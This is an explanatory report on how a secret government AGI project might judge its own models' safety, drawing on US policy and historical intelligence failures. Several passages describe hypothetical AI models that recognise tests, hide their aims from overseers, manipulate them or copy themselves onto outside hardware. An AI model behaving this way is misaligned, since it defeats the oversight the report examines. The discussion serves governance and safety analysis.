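# Independent safety assessment inside a classified national AGI project

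## What a classified AGI project would be and who would judge its models

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Private companies are doing most of the work towards it, and they publish some of what they learn about their models' dangers. A national government could build AGI itself, in a secret programme that it ran or controlled. Someone inside that programme would have to judge whether each new model was safe, and would probably work for the people who wanted the model finished.

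Several arrangements could give that judge some independence, and most have a history in weapons and intelligence work. The main ones are evaluation teams that answer to someone outside the project, inspectors general (watchdogs inside government agencies with legal powers to investigate them), outside experts with security clearances, compulsory records of staff dissent, and access for the legislature. How well any of them could work depends on what judging safety involves and how secret programmes control information.

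A safety assessment is a judgment, based on tests and other evidence, of how likely a model is to cause serious harm if its builders train it further or deploy it. Testers might check whether the model can break into computer networks, help a novice make a biological weapon or mislead the people supervising it. The assessment is partly a forecast, because the decision to train the model further or deploy it depends on what the model will do later, and tests show only what it did under test conditions.

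In a classified project, few people could make that judgment. A clearance is official permission to see classified information up to a given level, such as secret or top secret. The most sensitive programmes also divide information into compartments, each open only to cleared people named on its access list. An engineer with a top-secret clearance still cannot read a compartment's files until the officials who run it add the engineer's name. Those officials would therefore decide who could assess an AGI model.

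Much of the danger could arise before a model is released. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the organisation that built it, for instance to write code or run the experiments that lead to the next model. A secret project might deploy its models only in this way. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes several ways internal deployment could go wrong. A thief could steal the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. Its own developers could misuse it. A capable enough model could copy itself onto outside hardware, manipulate its overseers, or speed up AI research until people could no longer follow it. Some of this could happen before training ended.

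### Forms a project could take

The most direct route is nationalisation. The government would take over the leading laboratories, and their researchers would become public employees or even members of the armed forces.

A contracted consortium would look more familiar, because the United States already buys its fighter aircraft from private firms such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The government could buy AGI similarly, through a joint venture with AI laboratories and cloud computing companies. The firms would keep their names and shareholders, and the government would set the goals and provide much of the money.

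In the loosest form, private laboratories would keep running their own research, but the government would vet their staff, guard their data centres and decide which results to classify. Mild versions of some of these measures are already official policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to offer willing companies help with vetting personnel and with securing their data centres physically and digitally, but it does not classify the companies' research.

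Companies might not have much choice. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel firms to accept contracts that national defence requires, and gives some control over the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government could use these powers to monopolise the computing that large training runs need. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day), even though the government had not nationalised any company. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but its feasibility is disputed, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

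The project's form matters to an assessor because it largely determines who pays the assessor's salary. In a nationalised laboratory, government employees would check the work of other government employees, quite possibly under the same director. In a consortium, the assessor might work for a contractor whose income depended on the project continuing. In a private laboratory under classification, assessors would answer to both the company, which could dismiss them, and the government, which could withdraw their clearances.

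### Who has proposed or forecast one

People in this debate often compare a national AGI project to the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. In its 2024 annual report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability.

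In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would approve trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought literal nationalisation was possible but less likely than defence contracting, a joint venture or a more or less voluntary merger of the laboratories.

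The argument rests heavily on security. Aschenbrenner thinks that no private company could keep a determined Chinese intelligence service from stealing its models, and that no chief executive should have sole command of what would be a military technology. Aschenbrenner also considers safety, imagining leaders who learn that some of their measurements of a model look ambiguous and that the next generation might go awry. They could delay the next training run by three months, but the latest intelligence indicates that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The people weighing the safety evidence here are the same people who fear losing the race, a problem that independent assessment is supposed to ease. Aschenbrenner admits to not being confident that a government would cope well, and argues only that startups would cope worse.

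Others doubt that a single project is either inevitable or wise. The research organisation Forethought, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), guessed, very uncertainly, that centralising Western development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. A single project would reduce racing between Western companies, but it would also remove the rival developers who have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. Its internal checks would be policies, which its leaders could reverse more easily than they could escape competition. Every safeguard for assessors is a policy of this kind, so it would have the same weakness.

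Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that the Manhattan Project comparison is now everywhere in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The comparison also has critics. One objection, which Gibbons takes from two other experts, is that nuclear weapons were never released to the public as a general-purpose technology that users could keep improving. The harm from a released model depends on what its many users later do with it, rather than on a government's decision, as with launching a warhead.

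This objection is weaker against a project that never releases its models. But another difference between a secret AGI project and the bomb programme matters more for assessment. An AI model could be at work inside the laboratory from the week its training ended, perhaps helping to design its successor, whereas a stored bomb does nothing until someone uses it. Assessors would therefore have no single moment of use on which to concentrate their checks.

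### Whether such a project exists

By early December 2026 the United States had not announced a project of this kind, and no other government was widely known to have done so. China's plans are harder to establish from outside, and any government might have reason to keep such a project secret, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that none exists.

Some American initiatives could be mistaken for a classified AGI project because of their names or aims. In October 2026 President Donald Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes it as a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. The announcement included no plan to build a model. The name comes from the president's campaign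 to rename AI "Super Intelligence", or SI (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, 2026). The Genesis Mission is a federal programme to apply AI to scientific discovery (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2025).

The June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, comes closer to planning an AGI project, though its public text sets no such goal. It mainly instructs national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but allows them to develop AI technologies internally where commercial products are unsuitable for security or mission reasons. It also calls for a classified annex and a plan to commission high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". A government that wanted to start an AGI project could build on some of this.

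### The nearest existing arrangement: Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order is the closest thing the United States has to a classified process for judging advanced AI, though the models belong to private companies. It gave officials 60 days to build that process.

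It starts with a benchmark, a standard set of classified tests that measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The treasury secretary, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the homeland security secretary develop the tests together and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The secretary of war acts through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The homeland security secretary acts through the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency.

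The NSA director then decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and representatives from the defence department. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

The process is voluntary. A company can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, and can help choose those partners. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order expressly creates no licence or permit, so a company can release a covered model whatever the tests find. In practice, the government has had other means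 of pressure. The administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The benchmark measures only what a model could do in a cyberattack or in defence against one, not whether it deceives its operators or resists correction. A model with a modest score could still do both. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as continuing a shift from AI safety, meaning aligning models with human values, towards AI security, meaning protecting AI from outside threats. It also notes that the process could miss risks even within its scope, because developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find them.

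The NSA director helps to set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors, and proposes adding outside assessors. The NSA knows more about hacking than almost any other body, which is a reason to give its director both roles. But that expertise does not help much if the threshold itself is wrong, because the same mistake would carry over into every later decision and outsiders could not see it. The order also does not require any report to Congress.

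### The dispute over secrecy

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), handled most federal testing of AI models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allowed work in classified environments, according to Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, Tom's Hardware reported.

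A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies put the order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's unnamed sources, one of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and CAISI would keep testing models internally. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did.

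On 26 June Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican party, objected to the pause in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and supported the effort to secure American systems, but asked that CAISI's research remain open to publication as far as possible, because outside researchers build on it.

Despite the pause, CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it nine days later. The assessment found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) when it was released, with overall abilities similar to those of an American model from the previous December. Publishing that finding did not hurt any American company or agency, so it is weak evidence of how officials would treat an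 awkward result about one. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's page on the renamed centre, it now leads "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

The White House also decided not to publish the rules of the new process, a voluntary framework that officials finished by the August deadline. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would receive the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, explained that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but the framework itself is unclassified and the White House chose to withhold it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

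The first kind is defensible, because a published hacking test could help attackers and could also help a developer train a model to score just below the line. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepted that some details of the evaluations should stay secret, but saw no justification for hiding safer information such as the definition of a covered model. It argued that targeted restrictions could protect the dangerous parts, and that blanket secrecy would damage the credibility of the whole process.

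The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request government records, and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret in early November.

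### When the government is also the builder

Despite its secrecy, the order separates the company that builds a model from the government agency that tests it. The company can decline to take part. Once it releases the model, academics, security firms and competitors can run their own tests and may find problems the NSA missed. In a national AGI project, by contrast, the executive branch would pay for the model, set the standard, run the tests and decide who could read the results.

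An adverse finding would also matter more inside an AGI project, because it could halt a programme that leaders were relying on for the country's security. For commercial models, a designation under the order only makes an early look at the model possible, so an honest finding does the government little harm. The NSA is not a wholly disinterested judge of these models, though, since NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to get the most advanced ones to their staff "without delay".

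Even the order's timetable would not carry over. Its 30-day period ends on the date a company shares its model with trusted partners. A model used only internally has no such date, so a process built around release would never require anyone to examine it.

The September 2025 report by Hastings-Woodhouse, written on a research fellowship, is the most detailed published design for a government-run AGI project. It considers a scenario in which the US government brings AGI development into a single project under its direct control, and it draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is likely or desirable, and asks how to reduce the risks if it happens. The report proposes seven safety features: information escalation, pause protocols, board oversight, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a designated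 verification project and an automated research plan.

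## Why a secret project may misjudge its own models

Whether a government project would need safety features like these depends on how far it can be trusted to judge its own models. The argument for distrust has four premises. The project's leaders want to conclude that the model is safe enough for work to continue. The assessors depend on those leaders for their pay, promotion and access. Secrecy shuts out people who would otherwise catch a mistake. And the evidence is ambiguous enough to support the conclusion the leaders want.

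Safety assessments are vulnerable when an assessor has an unclear result, a boss who hopes for good news and no outside critics. Any one of these conditions alone does little damage. A bridge that cannot carry its load will visibly crack, however much the engineer's boss wants it to be sound. Where outsiders can repeat a test, a timid assessor's mistake probably won't last long. When all three conditions are present, the usual outcome is what political scientists call politicisation, the bending of an assessment towards what leaders want to hear. Leaders can cause it with a direct order, but quieter incentives can have the same effect, and the assessor may not notice them.

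Test results for AI models are often ambiguous. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, but it may also have learned to recognise tests, or it may behave well only in conditions like those the testers thought to create. The results would look the same in all three cases.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, applied this argument to AI in 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He guessed that a frontier capability typically exists for three to nine months before its public announcement. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to extend that period because they would fear a public backlash, a shutdown and faster rivals. Meanwhile, they would use the secret system to automate their research and build stronger systems.

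In this scenario, a few dozen people would assess whether the newest models were trustworthy. A similarly small group of company leaders and selected executive branch officials would read their reports and decide which concerns to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because any of them might leak information. Kokotajlo also expected the project's leaders to tell the president about the project early, for a cynical reason. A president who already knew about it would be more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than as a source of information.

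Kokotajlo divides alignment failures, in which a system does not pursue the goals its builders intend, into two kinds. In the first, the system tries to stop people from noticing and fixing the problem. In the second, it does not, and ordinary testing has a fair chance of finding the fault. He argues that a single failure of the first kind could be catastrophic once a system is more capable than its overseers and has broad permissions. He thought secret development would most likely produce a misaligned superhuman system that its small group of overseers believed to be aligned.

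He once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would set off a race, but he changed his mind after concluding that the race was happening anyway. He proposes that a developer keep its model's weights secret but publish its best internal test scores and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models it uses internally. The developer would also publish a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He estimates that these measures would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking the safety case and studying the models.

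Kokotajlo concedes that openness would let some dangerous people learn some things sooner. He thinks leaders would exaggerate this drawback, because China's government would probably learn most of this information by spying anyway. He notes that the Manhattan Project kept its secret from Congress better than from Stalin. He also accepts that the same small group would still make the decisions, though it would hear from more critics first.

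All of this is a forecast, and its numbers are guesses. But some records of past secret government programmes are now public, so we can check the premises against at least some evidence.

### The CIA interrogation programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons. It used what it called enhanced interrogation techniques, such as waterboarding and up to 180 hours of sleep deprivation, on at least 39 of them. Two contract psychologists devised the methods, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the CIA's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014). They came from an air force school that prepares American personnel for capture, and neither had worked as an interrogator.

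The psychologists drew up the list of interrogation techniques and used them on some of the CIA's most important prisoners. They also assessed whether prisoners, including those they were interrogating themselves, were psychologically fit to undergo more, and whether the programme was working. In 2005 they formed a company to do this work, and it received $81 million before the contract ended in 2009. By 2008 contractors made up 85% of the workforce in the CIA's main interrogation unit.

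Several people, including the national security adviser and the CIA's inspector general, asked for a proper evaluation. The reviews that followed were weak. Two senior officers from outside the unit that ran the programme relied on briefings from that unit's staff. They concluded that measuring the techniques' effectiveness would break federal rules on human experiments, but still called the programme a "success". In 2005 the CIA asked two people it did not employ to review the programme. One admitted lacking the expertise to judge the techniques but called it a "great success". The other saw no objective way to tell whether the techniques worked.

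The 2005 review suggests that using outside assessors may not be enough. One of the two outside reviewers said that the review relied heavily on the programme's staff being willing to provide facts. Only the reviewer who refused to draw a conclusion was not swayed towards the desired answer.

Secrecy kept out others who might have objected. The CIA refused the FBI director's requests for access to prisoners and, at the White House's direction, did not brief the secretaries of state and defence on the programme's specifics until September 2003. Interrogators and medical staff inside the CIA raised doubts, but managers regularly overrode them, and supervisors sometimes told officers not to put their concerns in writing. The committee checked 20 of the counterterrorism successes that the CIA most often credited to the techniques and found every claim wrong in fundamental respects. In some cases,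 the prisoner's information had no connection to the success.

The CIA (2014), in a reply sent to the committee in 2013, listed the psychologists' conflict of interest among its own failures. It argued that headquarters had dealt with part of the problem early in 2003 by barring contractors from issuing the official psychological assessment of a prisoner. Yet the contract with the psychologists' later company again called for them to evaluate their own techniques. The CIA (2014) said it had since removed such clauses, which had left contractors "grading their own work".

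Whether the interrogations produced useful intelligence remains in dispute. John Brennan, the CIA's director when the study came out, said that they had helped to thwart attacks and save lives, as Good Morning America reported. The committee's Republican minority also defended the programme as effective. But the CIA did not defend its evaluations. Bennett and Danzer (2014), in *Findings, Conclusions and Areas of Dispute Between the SSCI Report, the Minority*, compared the three positions and found that the agency largely agreed with the committee on this point. The agency accepted that it had never made a comprehensive, independent analysis of whether the techniques worked, and thought it impossible to know in hindsight whether gentler methods would have produced the same information. On the agency's later account, the people running the programme had spent years claiming that it worked without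 a sound way of knowing whether it did.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 a brigade of about 1,500 Cuban exiles, trained by the CIA, landed in Cuba to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated and captured it within two days. The plan depended on the landing setting off a popular uprising. The CIA employed analysts who could have advised on whether Cubans would rise, but the planners made that judgment themselves.

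In *Inspector General's Survey of the Cuban Operation*, the CIA's inspector general, Kirkpatrick (1961), traced the mistaken conclusion that a landing would trigger an uprising to the project's organisation. In September 1960, the project's chief had set up a four-officer intelligence unit inside the paramilitary section, under the marine colonel who was preparing the invasion. The unit interpreted information from across the government, including reports from the section's own agents, for the invasion plans. Kirkpatrick thought its officers were too involved in the preparations to be objective, and that this had undoubtedly influenced the conclusion about an uprising. That conclusion then helped to justify the invasion.

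The project also had a regular intelligence section that might have provided a check, but compartmentalization shut it out. Its head could not enter the project's war room, had no clearance for aerial photographs and was not invited to staff meetings. In the final weeks, the section could not read the paramilitary section's incoming cables.

Another part of the CIA had already judged the situation correctly. On 27 January 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the agency's Board of National Estimates, sent the director a secret memorandum arguing that Castro's position would probably grow stronger. The board doubted that Cubans were eager to rise up against Castro. It did not know that anyone was planning an invasion, according to a chronology quoted by the A-Mark Foundation. Other official estimates put Castro's army at 32,000 men and his militia at 200,000. Kirkpatrick found that the CIA had no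 evidence that Cubans in significant numbers could or would join the invaders.

By the eve of the Bay of Pigs landing, the CIA's project had become hard to stop. Its headquarters branch had grown from 40 people to 588, and its cost from an estimated $4.4 million to more than $46 million. The exiles were restless, Guatemala's government wanted them out of its territory, and the rainy season was close. Calling off the landing would have embarrassed the CIA before the world, because newspapers had already reported the preparations. According to Kirkpatrick's survey, such pressures prevented the calm reappraisal that the latest estimates plainly warranted. An AGI project would face similar pressures, such as a costly training run nearing its end or a report that a rival was catching up.

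Not everyone accepts this account. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, thought President John F. Kennedy had doomed it by cancelling air strikes on the day of the landing, according to the National Security Archive (2026), a research group that collects declassified documents. Pfeiffer (2016), a CIA historian, also disputed the inspector general's findings in *Bay of Pigs Volume V*, a draft that the agency declined to publish as a finished history. Kirkpatrick answered the air-strike argument by saying that Castro's police had arrested tens of thousands of suspects right after the first bombing raid, two days before the landing. The arrests are fairly strong evidence that an uprising was unlikely even if the later strikes had gone ahead, but they don't show how much of the military defeat those strikes might have prevented.

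### Enemy troop numbers in Vietnam

In 1967 the US military command in Saigon told reporters it faced an enemy force of about 299,000 in South Vietnam. Sam Adams, a CIA analyst who worked from captured documents, concluded that the command had badly undercounted part-time guerrillas and village militia. The CIA came to think the true total was closer to 500,000.

*CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* (1998), by the former CIA officer Harold Ford, reconstructs the argument that followed. In August General Creighton Abrams, the deputy commander, warned Washington that counting the militia would push the total above 420,000 and that the press would draw gloomy conclusions. George Carver, the CIA's senior official on Vietnam, went to Saigon in September to negotiate. He reported that the commander, General William Westmoreland, had in effect forbidden any total above 300,000. Within days Carver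 accepted a compromise that took the militia out of the count. The formal estimate in November put enemy military strength at 223,000 to 248,000 and described the militia without giving a number.

The command could reasonably leave the militia out of its count of the troops it expected to fight, because many of them were old men, women or teenagers with poor weapons. Adams replied that they laid many of the mines and traps that were killing Americans. Since both ways of counting were defensible, officials could choose the one that suited them and still believe they were being honest. The Tet offensive, in which Communist forces attacked towns and cities across South Vietnam at the end of January 1968, shocked a public that had been hearing about progress. It did not prove that Adams's figures were right.

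Secrecy played little part in this error. An insider with full access found the problem and told his superiors, and for a while his agency backed him. The CIA was not part of the military, but its director still accepted the lower figure because he needed an estimate that the whole government would sign. An assessor with a separate employer and good access to the evidence can therefore still back down if the finding requires the consent of the people it would embarrass.

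The political scientist Joshua Rovner, in *Fixing the Facts* (2011), explains why the pressure came when it did. He argues that leaders politicise intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and face groups at home who could wreck it. They then want the intelligence agencies' authority on their side, and open disagreement from an agency becomes politically damaging. In 1964 CIA estimators questioned the domino theory, the idea that the loss of South Vietnam would bring down its neighbours. President Lyndon Johnson's administration mostly ignored them. By 1967 it was publicly claiming progress to a doubtful Congress and press, and a doubled estimate of enemy strength would have contradicted that claim.

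The CIA depended on the White House as much in 1964 as in 1967, so dependence cannot explain the difference between those years. Publicity explains it better. For an AGI project, Rovner's account suggests that assessors would face the most pressure after leaders had promised a result to people who could cut off the project's funding. Before making such a promise, leaders might leave an unwelcome report unread.

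### The case for a single secret project

There is a good case that a secret national project would judge its models better than private companies do. A company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a competitor. A government does not need revenue from its model, and it would have no domestic rival if it ran the only project in the country.

A single project could also apply one standard to every model, and the government could choose the strictest one that companies have published. Hastings-Woodhouse compared the safety frameworks that the leading companies had published by September 2025. OpenAI's framework called for new evaluations each time effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold increase.

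A single national project could also set rules for pausing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes written risk thresholds beyond which work must stop, and formal checkpoints where developers must present a safety case before continuing. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency halt. A risk monitoring team, separate from the people managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Rival firms would struggle to agree on such a system, and even more to comply with it.

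Forethought gives reasons to doubt that this advantage would survive. Competition pushes companies to publish safety research, and a lone project would lose that incentive. Teams inside the project might race each other. If the government had created the project to beat China, a pause could be politically hardest when it was most useful. The project might therefore replace a commercial race with a national one, and the leaders who set the pause thresholds would feel pressure to raise them.

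Secrecy may also help people speak frankly. The US Supreme Court accepted this in *United States v. Nixon* (1974), reasoning that advisers who expect publication may soften what they say to protect themselves. The Vietnam dispute fits this idea, since fear of press coverage was a large reason the numbers were lowered. By Rovner's theory, a leader who has made no public claim about a model also has less reason to distort an assessment of it.

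The interrogation programme is evidence against this view. It was secret, and managers still overrode the doubters. Although the CIA had no voters to persuade at first, it needed the White House, the Justice Department and a few members of Congress to let the programme continue. Nearly every secret programme depends on similar support. Secrecy probably makes people franker in private with colleagues they trust, but it does much less for someone whose frankness would endanger the programme, because that person has nobody else to tell.

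Secret programmes have sometimes checked themselves well. Manhattan Project physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. But they had a well-understood theory, which left little room for wishful thinking. Kokotajlo expects the equivalent arguments in an AGI project to involve fewer calculations and more speculation, because nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a trained model will have.

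### Errors that nobody ordered

Leaders and their pressures may not be the main problem. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that many of them come from ordinary reasoning by competent people. One case was the agency's failure to foresee the Iranian revolution of 1979. Analysts assumed the shah would crack down hard if the protests seriously threatened him. When he did not, they concluded the protests were not serious. Only the shah's fall could have shown them that the assumption was wrong. Jervis also thought political pressure was not the main cause of the mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

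Assessors of AI models could easily reason the same way. If they assume that a dangerous model would fail at least one of their tests, each clean result will strengthen their confidence that the model is safe, even though a model hiding its aims would also produce clean results. They could make this mistake without anyone pressuring them, even if they answered to Congress and had lifetime job security.

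Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in the best-known intelligence failures usually came from the decision-makers who received the intelligence rather than from the people who collected or analysed it. Reorganising the analysts does not fix that problem and can create new ones. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against every consensus, for example, colleagues soon learn to discount someone whose job is to disagree. If warnings become more frequent, leaders hear more false alarms and take the next warning less seriously. Betts thought that reform could improve matters at the margin, but that some failures were inevitable.

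This is a serious limit on what independence can do, but the Bay of Pigs is not a very good example of it. The planners' error was perhaps an ordinary one, since people who work day and night on a plan tend to believe in it. Nearby specialists needed no special brilliance to avoid the error, because they were not planning an invasion. It would have been easy to show them the plan. Betts's pessimism has more force on the question of whether Kennedy would have listened.

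Assessors could guard against the kind of error Jervis describes, which a new chain of command would not fix, by writing down before testing which results would change their minds. If no possible result would, they would learn little from the test. Including assessors with different assumptions would also help, though a secret project would have fewer to choose from.

### How far to trust the record

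These cases cannot show how often secret programmes misjudge their own work, because governments investigate disasters and scandals rather than programmes whose managers assessed them correctly. The files of a correctly assessed programme may also stay classified for decades because no one is pressing for their release. Anyone who generalises from the public record is therefore likely to overestimate how often secret self-assessment goes wrong.

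Records of some failures are missing as well. John McCone, who became the CIA's director after the Bay of Pigs, burned most of the 20 copies of the inspector general's survey to keep it from critics, according to the National Security Archive. His deputy had warned that unfriendly readers could use it to attack the whole agency. The public couldn't read it until the late 1990s, after the archive had spent several years filing freedom of information requests. The CIA destroyed videotapes of interrogations in 2005, and it kept almost no detailed records for 2002 at the prison that held more than half of its detainees. Some important Vietnam cables became public because Westmoreland sued the broadcaster CBS over a 1982 documentary. Because records of both successes and failures are missing, nobody can say with confidence which way the surviving sample is biased.

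The investigators also had limits. Kirkpatrick interviewed about 125 CIA employees, but he expressly made no judgment on anyone outside the agency, so his survey could not assess Kennedy's share of the blame. The Senate committee's staff read more than six million pages of CIA material but did not interview CIA officials. According to the foreword from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, many of those officials faced a criminal investigation at the time, and the staff used older interviews instead. In MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014), the committee's minority called the study a "prosecutor's brief", a phrase it attributed to Brennan. All of these investigators also knew the outcome, which makes warning signs look clearer than they were.

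The most reliable evidence in the record comes from admissions that hurt the people making them. The CIA conceded that contractors had judged their own methods, though it had every reason to deny it. In the same reply, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, it said the most important lesson it had drawn from the study was the need to evaluate its covert actions more objectively. Claims about what would have happened with independent assessment are much weaker. Comparing secret programmes that had independent assessors with similar ones that did not would provide better evidence, but most of the files needed for that comparison, if they exist, are still classified.

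## What makes an assessor independent

That comparison requires first deciding which assessors count as independent. An assessor who looks independent on an organisation chart may still depend on others for facts or approval. The CIA consulted two outside reviewers in 2005, but one of them said the review relied on the interrogation programme's staff for its facts. In 1967 the CIA's analysts had good evidence and did not work for the generals in Saigon, but their estimate needed the generals' agreement.

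To judge how independent an assessor is, it helps to know who appoints them, who can dismiss them, who pays for the work, and what they may see. It also helps to know who receives the finding, whether anyone may alter it first, and whether it can stop a decision or only inform one.

Most real oversight bodies meet some of the conditions for independence but not others. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at the plants and laboratories where the Department of Energy makes and maintains nuclear weapons. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the president appoints up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The department must let the board into its facilities and answer its recommendations, but it can reject them, and the board has no power to stop the department's work.

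Making an assessor more independent in one respect can make them less so in another. If an assessor can halt a project, for instance, leaders have more reason to control who gets the job.

### Separate offices, devil's advocates and experts

Giving assessors their own office and manager doesn't by itself make them independent. It protects them from pressure from the engineers whose work they check, who may be rushing to meet a deadline, but not from a director who is in charge of both groups and has promised the president a result.

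Some organisations assign people to find fault. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team whose job is to show how the company's safety techniques and evaluations could fail. Such a team can find real problems, but it works for the organisation it criticises. Critics who are playing a part may also be less useful than sincere ones. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 paper by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, reports a laboratory experiment in which people came up with more and better solutions when they faced someone who really disagreed than when they faced someone playing devil's advocate.

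An assessor with complete legal protection but little knowledge of AI could easily miss a dangerous flaw, and few people understand both AI and auditing. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic concepts about catastrophic risk. The experts' familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how they saw the risk. Whoever defines expertise may therefore also determine, perhaps unintentionally, how worried the assessors will be.

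### Independent of whom

An assessor is independent of someone in particular. The Commerce Department's testing centre can criticise a Google model without worrying about Google's reaction, because Google does not pay the centre's staff. If the government built the model, the centre's director and the project's director would both ultimately answer to the president.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and parts of the nonprofit MITRE, assess commercial models under the current executive order. These centres have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. That is an advantage when the NSA's director both helps write the standard and applies it to companies' models. But the Defense Department is a major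 sponsor of these centres, so if it also ran the AGI project, they would be assessing their own customer's model.

A private nonprofit such as METR, which has evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic, is outside the government, but its staff would need the government's permission to enter a classified project. Congress is independent of the president, but its members may be just as afraid of losing to China. Even an assessor that nobody controls can share the project's belief that delay is the greater danger.

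### Six ways to defeat an assessor

Leaders who dislike an assessor's findings have six main ways to defeat them. Each has a protection that answers it, at least on paper.

| What leaders can do | What protects the assessor |
|---|---|
| Replace the assessor | Someone outside the project makes the appointment, and the law limits dismissal |
| Cut the assessor's resources | Congress sets a separate budget that covers staff and computing |
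| Refuse access | The assessor has a legal right to the model, its records and its builders, and the project cannot revoke the assessor's clearance |
| Narrow the remit | The law fixes the remit, and the assessor can open new inquiries |
| Withhold or rewrite the finding | The assessor sends the full text directly to someone outside the project |
| Hear the finding and proceed anyway | The project needs the assessor's consent, or a named leader must overrule the finding in writing |

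The earlier cases show several of these pressures. The Bay of Pigs planners denied access by keeping the project's own intelligence chief out of the war room. In Vietnam, the military command in effect narrowed the remit by insisting that the count exclude the militia. Replacement is the most visible pressure, as when President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

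Leaders need only one effective form of pressure to compromise an assessor's independence, and the less visible forms are less risky for them. A dismissal may reach the newspapers even from a secret programme, but few people will notice if leaders narrow the question they ask an assessor. The number of protections an assessor has is therefore a poor guide to how well protected the assessor is. A right to report to Congress is of little use to an assessor who has seen only the results the project chose to share.

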